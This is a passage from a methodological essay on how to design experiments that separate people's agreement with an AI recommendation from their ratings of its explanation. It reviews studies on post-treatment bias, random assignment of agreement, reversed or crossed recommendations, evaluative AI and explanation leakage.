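*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) shows that this kind of bias can be of any size and in either direction. The paper demonstrates it with an experiment in which 1,234 people read a short biography of a judge on the Colorado Supreme Court. For a random half, the biography added that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible pick for the US Supreme Court. Participants then said how likely they would be to vote to keep the judge in office, on a four-point scale, and how liberal or conservative they thought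 the judge was.

| Analysis | Estimated effect of mentioning Trump |
|---|---|
| **Everyone, no adjustment** | −0.214 |
| **Adjusted for how far participants placed themselves from the judge** | −0.057 (not significant) |
| **Only people who placed themselves close to the judge** | +0.257 |
| **Only people who placed themselves further away** | −0.460 |

Only the first figure is a sound estimate. Reading about Trump made people think the judge was more conservative, so it changed who felt close to the judge. Those who felt close after reading about Trump were about one point more conservative on a seven-point scale than those who felt close without reading about him. The positive effect in the third row comes from comparing two different groups of people.

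Participants in that experiment stated their own politics beforehand but gave their view of the judge afterwards, so the measure of distance between the two was still unreliable. The same problem would arise if researchers gave people a values questionnaire at the start but asked at the end how well the AI's recommendation fitted those values.

Even specialists often make this mistake. Montgomery and colleagues checked 75 experimental articles published in three leading political science journals from 2012 to 2014, and found that 46.7% adjusted for, or selected participants by, something the treatment might have changed. In 12%, the article's own results showed that the treatment had changed it.

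Dropping participants can cause the same problem as adjusting. In the dropout study, the hidden instruction was part of the explanation. If Spillner and colleagues had kept only people who followed it, they would have selected careful readers, and the people who remained might have differed between the bar chart and the written description. Putting the attention check before any explanation avoids this. Adjusting for trust in the system or time spent reading is also unsafe.

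*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, which tested an AI adviser that sometimes declined to give advice, adjusts for how long people took after seeing the AI's response. But it also reports the main result without any adjustments, and the result is similar, so readers can see that the conclusion doesn't depend on adjusting for time.

In a study with many cases, explanations can influence people's initial agreement with the AI even if every initial judgment is recorded before the matching recommendation. People may learn from the explanations of early cases and so agree with the AI more often in later ones. If they learn more from one type of explanation, their later initial judgments depend partly on which type they saw. The remedy is to collect all the initial judgments before showing the first explanation, as Chanda and colleagues did by having clinicians diagnose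 skin lesions without AI in the first phase.

### Why people disagree in the first place

Researchers can randomly assign explanations, but not participants' prior opinions. People who disagree with a recommendation may therefore differ from people who agree in ways that affect their ratings.

Expertise is one such difference. Suppose 100 laypeople rate an explanation 6 and 100 experts rate it 4, whether or not they agree with the recommendation. If 75 of the laypeople agree but only 25 of the experts do, the average rating is 5.5 among people who agree and 4.5 among people who disagree. Expertise, rather than agreement bias, accounts for the entire one-point gap.

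People who consider themselves experts respond differently to AI advice. In the study of AI abstention, 455 people made financial decisions, and the researchers measured how often they accepted the AI's recommendation on two final decisions, where it always differed from their first choice. Among people who had received advice on every decision, those in the top 30% for self-rated expertise accepted the recommendation 38% of the time, compared with 73% for everyone else. The researchers asked about expertise at the start, so adjusting for it was safe.

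Hard cases and wrong recommendations also tend to come with both more disagreement and weaker explanations. Giving each case its own baseline in the regression controls for much of this, because it compares people who read the same explanation of the same recommendation, but it doesn't remove differences between those people. People who disagree with a wrong recommendation often know better, and their low ratings may be fair, while people who disagree with a right one are more likely to have missed something. Researchers should therefore report the ratings gap between people who agree and people who disagree separately for right and wrong recommendations.

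Bansak (2017), in *A Generalized Framework for the Estimation of Causal Moderation Effects*, imagines an experiment that gives civil servants in randomly chosen towns extra training. The training helps more in towns with more civil servants per head. This result is enough to decide which towns to train first, but it doesn't show that hiring more civil servants would make the training work better, because those towns may differ in other ways.

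The same distinction applies to the invented ratings of plain and detailed explanations, if researchers assigned the explanations at random and recorded agreement beforehand:

| Estimate | Value | Is random assignment of explanations enough? |
|---|---|---|
| **Advantage of the detailed explanation if half of readers agree** | 0.75 | Yes |
| **Its advantage among people who disagreed** | 1.0 | Yes |
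| **Its advantage among people who agreed** | 0.5 | Yes |
| **Difference between those two advantages** | 0.5 | Yes, as a description of the two groups |
| **How much agreeing raises a rating** | 2.0 or 1.5 | No |
| **How much the advantage would shrink if people who disagreed came to agree** | 0.5 | No |

Agreement bias is only part of how much agreeing raises a rating, so this design can't measure the bias separately. It can still compare two explanations fairly. If researchers assign explanations at random within each case, about the same share of people will agree in both groups, so the raw comparison is already fair and adjusting for agreement mainly makes the estimate more precise.

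Adjustment is most needed, but also least reliable, when each method comes with different recommendations, as with methods A and B. In that case, the rows marked "yes" might not hold, because the recommendations may differ in difficulty and accuracy as well as in how many people agree with them.

To estimate the effect of agreement itself, researchers have to make further assumptions. In Bansak's approach, they estimate the gap in ratings between people who agreed and people who disagreed among those who saw one explanation, adjusting for differences such as expertise. They then do the same for the other explanation and subtract one gap from the other. This works only if they have measured everything that affects both agreement and ratings, which they can't check from the data. They can calculate how strong an unmeasured difference would have to be to explain the result, or avoid the problem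 by assigning agreement at random.

### Whether asking first changes the answer

Recording an initial judgment turns a one-step procedure, in which people see the AI's recommendation immediately, into a two-step one. The objection is that people who have just committed to an answer may defend it. They would then resist the AI more, and perhaps rate its explanations lower, than if they had not been asked first. Some may have had no opinion until the question forced them to pick one.

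Spillner and colleagues found some evidence of commitment. The longer participants had spent on their first choice, the less likely they were to switch when the AI disagreed. The reported odds of switching fell by 18% for each doubling of that time. But the study didn't randomly assign the times, and people who thought for longer may have had better reasons for their choice.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the procedures directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, with help from an AI system that gave its confidence in each finding but no reasons. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after making their own diagnosis.

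| | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Final diagnosis matched the AI** | 91% | 89% |
| **Reported a finding that the AI had flagged** | 71% | 65% |
| **Found the AI useful** | 36% of images | 17% of images |
| **Said the AI made them more accurate (1 to 7)** | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| **Said the AI made them faster (1 to 7)** | 4.2 | 2.5 |

Radiologists in the two-step group changed only about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's. The two-step procedure had little effect on how often radiologists reported findings that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one, 67% of the one-step group and 65% of the two-step group reported it. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%.

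The two-step group's lower opinions of the AI matter most for rating studies, but they are uncertain with so few people. The difference in perceived speed is the clearest, and the differences in perceived usefulness and accuracy could be due to chance. The lower opinions may also reflect better judgment rather than a distortion. A radiologist who has just found a fracture alone knows that the AI added nothing, but one who saw the AI's output first can't tell whether they would have found the fracture without it.

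Asking first can also protect people from bad advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it in 64% of choices with the immediate designs and 48% with the slower ones. People found the slower designs more complex and trusted them slightly less (3.72 instead of 3.91 out of 5), although the difference in trust was not significant. These figures combine all three slower designs, so they don't isolate the effect of asking first.

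Other results suggest a smaller effect. Fogliato and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen in which making people predict first improved accuracy only marginally, and an earlier experiment in which Fogliato found no difference between the procedures.

A one-step procedure can also influence people's judgments. In *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries of product reviews influenced people's opinions more when shown before the reviews than after them. Someone who sees the recommendation first may never form an independent view. Their rating then reflects how people respond when the recommendation comes first, but researchers have no initial judgment to compare it with.

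Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs*, formally analyse the choice between asking before and after a treatment. Asking beforehand may change how people respond to the treatment, while asking afterwards lets the treatment change the answer. Evidence from surveys is fairly reassuring about asking beforehand. A 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston found that measuring an opinion both before and after a treatment did not bias the estimated effect and made it much more precise. *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* followed up with six classic experiments and 13,163 participants, and concluded that repeated measures are better for most survey experiments. Deans-Browne and Singmann also found that belief had much the same effect on ratings of arguments whichever they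 asked about first. None of these studies involved AI advice, where a person has to decide whether to back down from a specific answer.

Commitment to an initial judgment is a limited problem when comparing explanations. If everyone gives an initial judgment, commitment affects both groups, and the comparison stays fair for people who have committed themselves. However, the result may not apply to people who see the AI's answer first, and commitment may widen the gap between people who agree with the AI and people who disagree.

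Researchers can test whether asking for an initial judgment affects the comparison between explanations by asking only a random half of participants for one. Suppose participants who were asked rate the detailed explanation 0.75 points higher than the plain one, and those who weren't asked rate it 0.70 points higher. Asking then made little difference. If the second figure were 0.20, the advantage would depend heavily on having asked. Researchers can estimate how ratings vary with agreement only from the half who gave initial judgments, so that half needs to be large enough on its own.

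Leaving weeks between the question and the explanation, as Edwards and Smith did with their arguments, may also weaken people's commitment to their answers. The delay works better for lasting opinions on subjects like the death penalty than for judgments like a diagnosis from an X-ray, which people can't make until they have seen the case. For such judgments, researchers can let people answer "no opinion yet" and analyse them as a separate group, so that a guess doesn't count as disagreement.

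## Varying the recommendation and the reasons independently

Statistical adjustment can't remove differences between people that nobody measured. The alternative is for researchers to decide by experiment who agrees with what. There are four main designs:

| Design | What the researcher varies | In the promotion example |
|---|---|---|
| **Random siding** | Whether the AI sides with the participant's initial judgment | A coin toss decides whether a parent who wants to decline is advised to decline or to accept |
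| **Reversed recommendation** | The recommendation, with the same reasons | "The hours are longer, and your children are growing more independent" leads to "accept" or to "decline" |
| **Changed reasons** | The reasons, with the same recommendation | "Decline, because your children need you" or "decline, because a bigger offer may come" |
| **Crossed design** | Both | Either recommendation, with either kind of reason |

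### Assigning agreement at random

In random siding, participants give an initial judgment, and researchers then randomly assign the AI to argue for or against it. Experts, generous raters and people who distrust AI are therefore about equally common among those the AI agrees with and those it contradicts. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues used this method in the self-diagnosis study, where the AI confirmed half of each person's diagnoses.

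Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, randomized whether the AI sided with the participant on opinions. Each of their 304 participants judged 12 opinions from an online debating forum and 12 factual claims. They rated their agreement with each on a slider that could not rest at the midpoint, so they had to take a side. They then read an AI response and rated their agreement again. The researchers had prepared responses for and against every opinion, and the AI took the participant's side half the time.

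Participants agreed with the AI's position on 50% of the opinions before they read its response and 65.2% afterwards. If the researchers had recorded agreement only at the end, they would have counted many participants who changed their minds as having agreed all along.

For the factual claims, the AI always gave the correct answer. Its answers matched 63.3% of participants' first answers and 80.0% of their final ones. Agreement was not random here, because anyone who disagreed with the AI was wrong.

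Having the AI agree or disagree at random would not fully solve this problem for factual questions. If participants are right on 63% of true-or-false questions and the AI agrees with them on a random half, it is right in 63% of the cases where it agrees and 37% of those where it disagrees, so its advice is still better when it agrees. The AI is also right only half the time overall, which participants may notice. Random agreement is therefore better suited to matters of opinion, or to questions nobody can answer yet.

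Participants also have to notice which side the AI is on. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants misread the AI's position in 9.8% of trials. If ratings depend on what people think the AI recommended, this would shrink a true gap of 2 points to about 1.6. Researchers can measure the problem by asking participants what the AI recommended, but participants answer after the explanation, so dropping those who answer wrongly, or adjusting for perceived agreement as Wu and colleagues did, can bring back the post-treatment problem. It is safer to base the main comparison on the randomly assigned side.

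A less obvious problem arises when most participants share an opinion. Suppose 80 people support a policy and 20 oppose it, and the AI sides with half of each group. Suppose also that the argument for the policy deserves a 5 and the argument against it a 4, and that everyone rates them fairly.

| | Read the argument for (5) | Read the argument against (4) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI agrees with them** | 40 supporters | 10 opponents | 4.8 |
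| **AI disagrees with them** | 10 opponents | 40 supporters | 4.2 |

Agreement seems to add 0.6 points, although nobody is biased. The gap appears because most of the people who agreed with the AI happened to read the better argument.

Researchers can control for agreement bias by calculating the rating gap between the two arguments separately for supporters and opponents, then averaging the two gaps. If supporters rate the argument for the recommendation 1 point higher than the argument against it, and opponents rate it 1 point lower, the average gap is zero. The two arguments don't have to be equally good, as long as people on both sides read both of them.

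### Keeping the reasons and reversing the recommendation

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran a classic experiment using the reversal design, reported in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*. They surveyed 151 Stanford students and picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each of the 48 read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not.

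One study compared neighbouring states with and without the death penalty, and the other followed murder rates over time. The researchers swapped the findings between the two methods, so some students read that a given method had found deterrence and others read that it had found none. If students had judged only the method, the finding would have made no difference to their judgements on average.

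The students first saw each study's result, then a description of its method and some criticisms. They rated how well the researchers had carried it out and how convincing it was, from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock (2020) give the average ratings in an appendix to *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*:

| | Supporters of the death penalty | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| **How well conducted: study finding deterrence** | 1.5 | −2.1 |
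| **How well conducted: study finding no deterrence** | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| **How convincing: study finding deterrence** | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| **How convincing: study finding no deterrence** | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Supporters rated the study that suited them 3.1 points higher for how well it was conducted, and opponents rated theirs 1.8 points higher. The average gap was about 2.5 points on a scale that spans 16. When Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people, the gaps were 3.2 and 2.8, an average of 3.0. The effect on ratings therefore replicated 35 years later with a different kind of participant.

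Lord and colleagues also concluded that reading the same mixed evidence had pushed the two sides further apart. That conclusion has held up less well. Everyone in the original experiment read one study on each side, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock randomly varied how many studies people read for and against deterrence, and found that beliefs moved towards the evidence. Even among people whose initial views were extreme, each study that found no deterrence lowered belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale.

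People can thus rate unwelcome evidence harshly and still be persuaded by it.

The original evidence that the two sides had moved apart was students' own reports of how their views had changed. Opponents said that the details of the study finding deterrence had made them believe in deterrence less. But according to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared people's answers before and after they saw the evidence has found the two sides moving apart. This is a reason to distrust answers to "did the explanation change your mind?"

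The same design would work for AI explanations. Researchers could show all participants the same facts about a job applicant, then tell half of them that the AI recommends hiring the applicant and the other half that it recommends rejecting the applicant. Deans-Browne and Singmann similarly used nearly identical texts that ended in opposite political conclusions.

### Keeping the recommendation and changing the reasons

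Holding the recommendation constant shows whether people favour explanations that give the reasons they themselves would have given. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026), in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?*, tested this with 167 people. The tasks were to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and whether someone would want a second date.

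Participants first judged some cases alone, and the researchers used their answers to estimate how much weight each person gave to each fact. In 50 further cases, participants made a choice, saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and chose again. The prediction was always the AI's real one. The explanation mixed the AI's weights with the participant's own:

weight shown = (1 − α) × AI's weight + α × participant's weight

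Suppose the AI gives education 60% of the weight and the participant gives it 20%. When α is 0, the explanation shows the AI's true 60%, and when α is 1, it shows the participant's 20%. When α is 0.75, it shows 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. Participants saw ten cases at each of five values of α, in random order, and did not know that anyone had altered the explanations.

For the income and dating predictions, people followed the AI significantly more often when α was 0.75 or higher. For dating, even an α of 0.25 had an effect. For the reoffending predictions, how often people followed the AI did not change significantly, but their trust and satisfaction rose.

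The reoffending result is the most useful one here. Agreement with the recommendation can't explain the higher ratings, because the researchers varied α at random without changing the predictions. Greater acceptance probably can't explain them either, since the researchers found no clear sign of it. People seem to have preferred explanations that cited factors they already thought mattered, even though those explanations described the AI less accurately.

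People could therefore rate an explanation method higher because it highlights familiar factors, even after researchers have fully controlled for agreement with the recommendation. This preference is a mistake if researchers want to know how well the explanation describes the AI. If they want to know how well the reasons support the prediction, the preference may be justified, provided people are right about which facts matter in predicting reoffending.

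Studies like this also require researchers to mislead people. When Yang and colleagues told participants what they had done, 71.8% objected to adjusting explanations in the reoffending task, and 95.2% said people should be told about such adjustments. Researchers who alter explanations should at least tell participants so when the study ends.

### Crossing recommendations with reasons

Changing only the recommendation or only the reasons leaves open how the two work together. Park and colleagues varied both in their study of AI advisors. In one dilemma, someone is burned out and has a major presentation to prepare for Monday, but their best friend Maya is anxious about her 30th birthday party. The four replies argued roughly as follows:

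| | Reasons about caring for a friend | Reasons about success |
|---|---|---|
| **Go to the party** | Maya has always been there for you, and your presence will reassure her | Keeping a demanding commitment under pressure builds your reputation |
| **Stay home and prepare** | You would be too exhausted to be good company, so give Maya your attention when you have some to give | The presentation tests your competence, and you need focus and rest |

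The 121 participants first rated how closely they resembled 21 short descriptions of people with different values. The researchers assumed that those who scored higher on caring for others than on achievement favoured going to the party. Three chatbots, told apart by colour, then replied to all eight dilemmas. For these participants, one argued for going because of Maya, one for going because of reputation, and one for staying home because of Maya. Each chatbot kept its role throughout so that participants could become familiar with it.

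After each dilemma, participants chose which advisor they would want to ask if they faced a similar decision. They most often chose the one that shared their reasons but opposed their presumed decision (40% of choices). This advisor was chosen 8.3 percentage points more often than the one that matched both their reasons and their decision (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 13.7). Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice that offers an alternative and defends it with reasons they care about.

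This preference weakened when participants had to choose advisors for new tasks. They imagined tasks such as apologising to a friend, giving $1,000 to charity or choosing between job candidates, and said which advisor they would consult and which they would let act for them. They also said which advisor, if any, they would let draft replies to friends who had asked for advice.

Among participants who picked an advisor, the balance shifted by 12.9 points from the advisor that matched only the reasons to the one that matched both the decision and the reasons. No advisor was reliably ahead any more. Participants rejected all three advisors in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% of choices about drafting and 38% of choices about letting an advisor act.

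People may care more about an advisor's decisions when the advisor will act for them. But participants also had to rely on their impressions from the earlier dilemmas, because they couldn't see what the advisors would say about the new tasks. The study can't separate these explanations.

### Checking that both sides read the same thing

A crossed design works only if readers can tell which option each reply recommends and which reasons it gives, and if people on both sides understand the replies equally well. If people who care about success misunderstood the arguments about friendship, their low opinion of those arguments would reflect confusion rather than disagreement.

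Park and colleagues had 42 people who did not take part in the main study read the replies and identify the option each one recommended and the value behind it. To pass, a reply needed at least 85% correct answers on both. Accuracy also had to differ by no more than 5 percentage points between people who shared the reply's value and people who did not.

These criteria are sensible, but the check was too small to apply them precisely. Each reply got only about five judgments, so a single mistake would lower its score to 80% and make it fail. A reply could therefore pass only if every reader understood it, so passing replies could not show a gap between the two groups. Even if the researchers had pooled all 408 judgments, and these were split evenly between the two groups, the margin of error on the gap would have been about 5 or 6 points. Detecting a 5-point gap for individual replies would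 require hundreds of readers per reply.

The readers identified the recommended option 98% of the time and the intended value about 90% of the time. They found it much harder to tell apart two replies that recommended the same option for different reasons, rating these pairs 3.02 on average on a scale from 1 (same reason) to 5 (clearly different reasons). This may be why participants in the main study chose the advisor that matched both decision and reasons only slightly more often than the one that matched the decision alone.

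A rating study should also measure how strong the reasons seem, because two replies can be equally clear while one makes a much better case. Park and colleagues had a language model score each reply's persuasiveness. The average was nearly the same whether the reasons were the usual ones for that option (4.06 out of 5) or the usual ones for the other option (4.00). But they didn't use these scores to select replies, and a language model's ratings are a poor substitute for those of human readers on both sides.

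### What the advisor study leaves open

The study by Park and colleagues nearly separates agreement with a recommendation from agreement with its reasons, but we can't determine from it how much agreement raises an explanation's rating.

Nobody asked the participants what they would do. Someone who cares deeply about friends may still think that a burned-out person should stay home, and would then agree with the advisor that supposedly opposed them. Participants' comments about their favourite advisor hint at this. In 31 of 95 comments, participants said that the advisor matched their own thinking, values or choices. Ten of these 31 favoured the advisor that supposedly opposed their decision, and nine favoured the one that matched both their decision and their values. The ten may have meant only that they shared the advisor's values, but asking for an initial judgment would have shown whether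 they also agreed with its recommendation.

The participants also had similar values, with 88% putting concern for others ahead of personal success. So in the four dilemmas that set these against each other, nearly everyone saw the same three replies in the same roles. If "stay home, for Maya's sake" was good advice, it would have helped the advisor that matched only the reasons, regardless of how people felt about agreement. The preference for that advisor was indeed stronger in these dilemmas. This is the same problem as with the 80 supporters and 20 opponents, and too few participants had the opposite priority to correct for it well.

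A person might also ask an advisor for a second opinion because it disagrees with them, even if they think another advisor argued better. And one advisor's share of the choices can rise only if another's falls, so the percentages don't show whether people thought all three explanations were good or all three were poor.

Finally, participants never saw an advisor that matched neither their decision nor their reasons. Suppose, as a made-up example, that people rate an explanation 6 when both match and 5 when only one does. If the effects of the two mismatches add up, an explanation that matches neither should get 4. If people stop listening once they dislike both, it might get 2. Ratings of the other three advisors can't be used to tell which is right.

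Including the missing advisor, which would have matched neither the participant's recommendation nor their reasons, would also have let researchers separate the effect of unusual reasoning from the effect of disagreement. The advisor that matched both always gave the usual reasons for its option, such as friendship as a reason to go to the party. The other two always had to support their option with reasons usually given for the opposite one, which can sound strained or original. The missing advisor would have given the usual reasons for the option the participant rejected.

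A study of agreement bias could fix most of these problems with small changes. It would record each participant's own decision, recruit similar numbers on both sides, include all four replies, and ask how strongly the reasons support the recommendation. Each participant could rate only one reply per dilemma, which would stop them from comparing replies and guessing the study's purpose.

### Finding reasons that fit both options

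Few real reasons support opposite recommendations equally well. If an AI system labels a film review "negative" and highlights the word "dreadful", the explanation stops making sense when the label is reversed, and participants are right to rate it lower. A word like "unpredictable" could support either label, but most explanations don't depend on words like that.

Park and colleagues began with 200 everyday dilemmas and used eight. They dropped most of the others because the two options did not appeal to clearly opposed values. One of the language models they used for sorting found such a conflict in only 57. Some of the reasoning in the final eight is still strained. For example, one reply advises a person who likes to pay their own way to let the boss buy dinner, on the grounds that departing from a rule is also a free choice.

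Researchers can avoid some of the difficulty by inventing the facts, as Lord and colleagues did. A table of murder rates can show either result equally clearly. Inventing facts works for statistics and test results but less well for moral reasons, and participants have to believe the evidence.

Language models make it easier to write suitable arguments in large numbers. *The Fairest Test*, an essay about experiments on motivated reasoning, recounts that writing an argument by hand for every consideration each respondent cared about was impractical until GPT-3 made it plausible. But if everyone reads a different text, researchers can't compare how people on opposite sides rate the same one. They could restore the comparison by also showing each tailored argument to someone on the other side.

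The reasons don't have to fit both options equally well if supporters and opponents both rate both versions, because averaging their gaps cancels out any advantage that one version has for everyone. Researchers should still avoid versions as lopsided as the "dreadful" review, because everyone gives an absurd explanation the lowest score, which hides any effect of agreement. The averaging also assumes that fair-minded people on both sides would see the same difference in quality between the two versions, and that assumption is open to a more serious objection.

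### What else changes when the conclusion is reversed

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that reversal experiments often can't show that people's political wishes distort their reasoning. Reversing a conclusion changes both how welcome it is and how well it fits people's other beliefs, and either change could affect their ratings.

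Suppose an opponent of the death penalty has read three sound studies that found no deterrent effect, and then reads a fourth that found one. The opponent has good reason to suspect a flaw in the fourth, even without wanting either result. A supporter who has read three studies that found an effect has equally good reason to suspect a study that finds none. Their ratings would show the same pattern as the Stanford students' ratings, without any motivated reasoning.

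The objection still applies when the AI is randomly assigned to agree or disagree with a participant. Random assignment doesn't change the participant's other beliefs, which will usually fit their own answer better than the opposing one.

The objection matters little for comparing two explanation methods, as long as both come with the same mix of welcome and unwelcome recommendations. But a researcher who attributes the whole gap between people who agree and people who disagree to agreement bias will probably overstate the bias.

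Asking people whether a reason, if true, would support the recommendation sets aside their reasonable doubts about the source, but their knowledge of the subject can still affect their answers. For example, an opponent of the death penalty who is told to assume that murder rates fell after a state introduced it may reasonably point out that rates were falling everywhere.

Researchers can also choose recommendations that participants find as plausible as the alternative. They could ask a parent for a salary that the new job is equally likely to exceed or fall short of within five years. The AI then says "higher" or "lower" and gives its reasons. By the parent's own estimate, each answer has a 50% chance of being right, so neither should change how reliable the AI seems. In the earlier formula, *p* / (*p* + 0.5), setting *p* to 0.5 leaves reliability at 0.5.

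If parents who hope for a high salary still rate the explanation for "higher" as better, and parents who hope for a reason to decline prefer the one for "lower", their wishes are the likely cause. But this test measures only the effect of wishes, not of prior beliefs, because the participants don't already believe either answer.

Researchers can also measure relevant beliefs beforehand and check whether the gap remains among people who share them. This helps when a few beliefs matter most, such as how strong someone thinks the earlier research on deterrence is. But researchers can't measure everything people know, and some of the beliefs they do measure may result from wishful thinking.

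In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) told participants to imagine that a study had produced the opposite result and ask themselves whether they would have judged it the same way. This instruction reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased did.

In a study of AI explanations, researchers could give this instruction to a random half of participants. The instruction adds no facts about the case, so if it narrows the gap between people who agree and people who disagree, some of the original gap was probably a mistake that people could correct on reflection. The instruction might also lead some participants to overcorrect and ignore justified doubts. Practice items with known answers would help show whether this happens.

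## Hiding the recommendation or removing prior opinions

People can only agree with a recommendation if they know what it is and have an opinion of their own. Researchers can therefore try to prevent agreement bias by hiding the recommendation or by asking about something nobody has an opinion on. They can also ask participants to predict the answers of an AI system that behaves unlike a person, so that participants' own opinions don't help them.

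All of these designs make a study less like ordinary use of AI advice. Hiding the recommendation also often fails, because participants can infer it from the reasons.

### Showing the explanation alone

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, compared three ways of giving advice about food. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as avocados being a significant source of fat, and each fact came up in three questions. Participants answered the first without help, got help from a simulated AI system with the second, and answered the third alone. This let the researchers test whether the help worked at the time and whether people had learned the fact. For comparison, participants answered questions about other facts without AI help and only found out afterwards whether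 they were right.

Each score is the fraction of the possible improvement that people made. For example, going from 60% correct to 80% scores 0.5, because the gain of 20 points is half of the 40 available.

| What the AI showed | Participants | Improvement with help | Improvement later, alone | Improvement later, without AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation and explanation** | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
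| **The same, after participants had answered** | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| **Explanation only** | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved people's choices, but people learned from the explanation only when it came without a recommendation. Gajos and Mamykina repeated the third experiment with new participants and got the same result. They think people who already have an answer see little need to work through the reasons. If so, hiding the recommendation could improve a rating study by getting participants to read what they are rating.

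The three designs were tested in separate experiments with different participants, which weakens the comparison between them. The on-screen arrows also differed, pointing to the explanation in the third experiment and to the recommended meal in the other two. The AI was always right, so the results don't show what happens when people work through a bad explanation.

Nobody rated the explanations, and people could infer the hidden recommendation from them. For example, if the question is about fat and only one meal contains avocado, "avocados are a significant source of fat" points to that meal. People did better with the explanation because they could make this inference, but it also let them agree or disagree with the AI as usual.

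### Explanations for several candidate answers

Another option is to explain several possible answers and ask which one is right. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) did this in *HIVE* with AI systems that identify birds in photographs. Participants saw a photograph and four candidate answers, each with an explanation but no species name. Few people can tell similar birds apart, so participants had to rely mostly on the explanations. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

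The researchers tested four explanation methods, with 50 participants in each test. GradCAM and BagNet shade the parts of the photograph that counted most. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photograph to parts of earlier ones. When the AI had identified the bird correctly, participants picked the right answer 71% of the time with GradCAM, 55% with ProtoPNet, 46% with BagNet and 34% with ProtoTree. (The ProtoTree task was slightly different, because participants had to work through the last two steps of a decision tree.)

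When the AI was wrong, participants using GradCAM found the right answer only 26% of the time. But when asked which answer the AI had chosen, they identified it 54% of the time. The explanation for the AI's choice apparently stood out even when that choice was wrong, so this design doesn't fully hide the recommendation either.

Kim and colleagues also showed people one answer at a time and asked whether it was right. With GradCAM, participants accepted 72% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones. This looks like a general willingness to believe an answer that comes with an explanation. Kim and colleagues call it confirmation bias, but participants had given no answer of their own and saw no species name. Asking people to choose between four candidates reduces the problem, because even someone who finds all four convincing has to pick one.

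The drawback of asking people to choose between explanations is that their choice shows which one seems best, but not whether any of them is good. Removing the names also removes part of the explanation, since a shaded beak is a better reason for "this is a crossbill" than for "this is option 3".

### Evidence for and against each option

An AI system can also present the case for every option and recommend none. Researchers call this evaluative AI. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) describe it as giving competing hypotheses with evidence for and against each. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts it with systems that "recommend and defend". In the promotion example, the chatbot would list reasons to accept and to decline, and leave the choice to the parent.

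The evidence on whether this helps people decide is mixed. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about each. The study scored the estimates by averaging the squared difference between each estimate and the truth (1 if the stranger earned more than the median, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

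| Help from the AI | Participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 62 | 0.200 |
| **Recommendation only** | 77 | 0.173 |
| **Evidence for and against** | 64 | 0.185 |
| **Recommendation and evidence** | 81 | 0.201 |
| **Evidence for and against, on request** | 91 | 0.230 |

The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. In the last group, only 63% of participants opened all the evidence every time. When people in that group described how they had decided, they mentioned an average of 1.6 facts, compared with 3.1 among people with no AI. The AI's evidence may have replaced some of their own thinking.

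*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested a similar approach on house prices, which participants classified as low, medium or high. According to Kornowicz, the approach improved decisions without slowing people down. Participants in that study saw some of the evidence automatically, which may partly explain the difference.

For a rating study, the bigger difficulty is that people still have opinions about the options. Like the students in Taber and Lodge's experiments, someone who wants to decline the promotion may rate the reasons for declining higher than the reasons for accepting. But everyone reads both sides, so researchers can compare how supporters and opponents rate the same reason.

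That comparison is less reliable if participants choose what to read, since they may skip the side they dislike. In Kornowicz's experiment, people mostly opened the evidence for and against within a few seconds of each other, but they had no stake in a stranger's income. A language model that builds on the user's own reasoning, as in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), would be a poor way to control for agreement because its reasons start from what the user already thinks.

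### When the reasons reveal the recommendation

A reason that favours one option usually reveals which option it is, which researchers call leakage. For example, a parent who reads "being around is how a parent cares for children" can tell that the chatbot's advice is against the promotion, even without seeing the recommendation.

Leakage is very common. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) used a language model to guess answers from human-written explanations. It estimated that about 85% of the explanations gave away the answer in a dataset of common-sense questions, and about 97% did in a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

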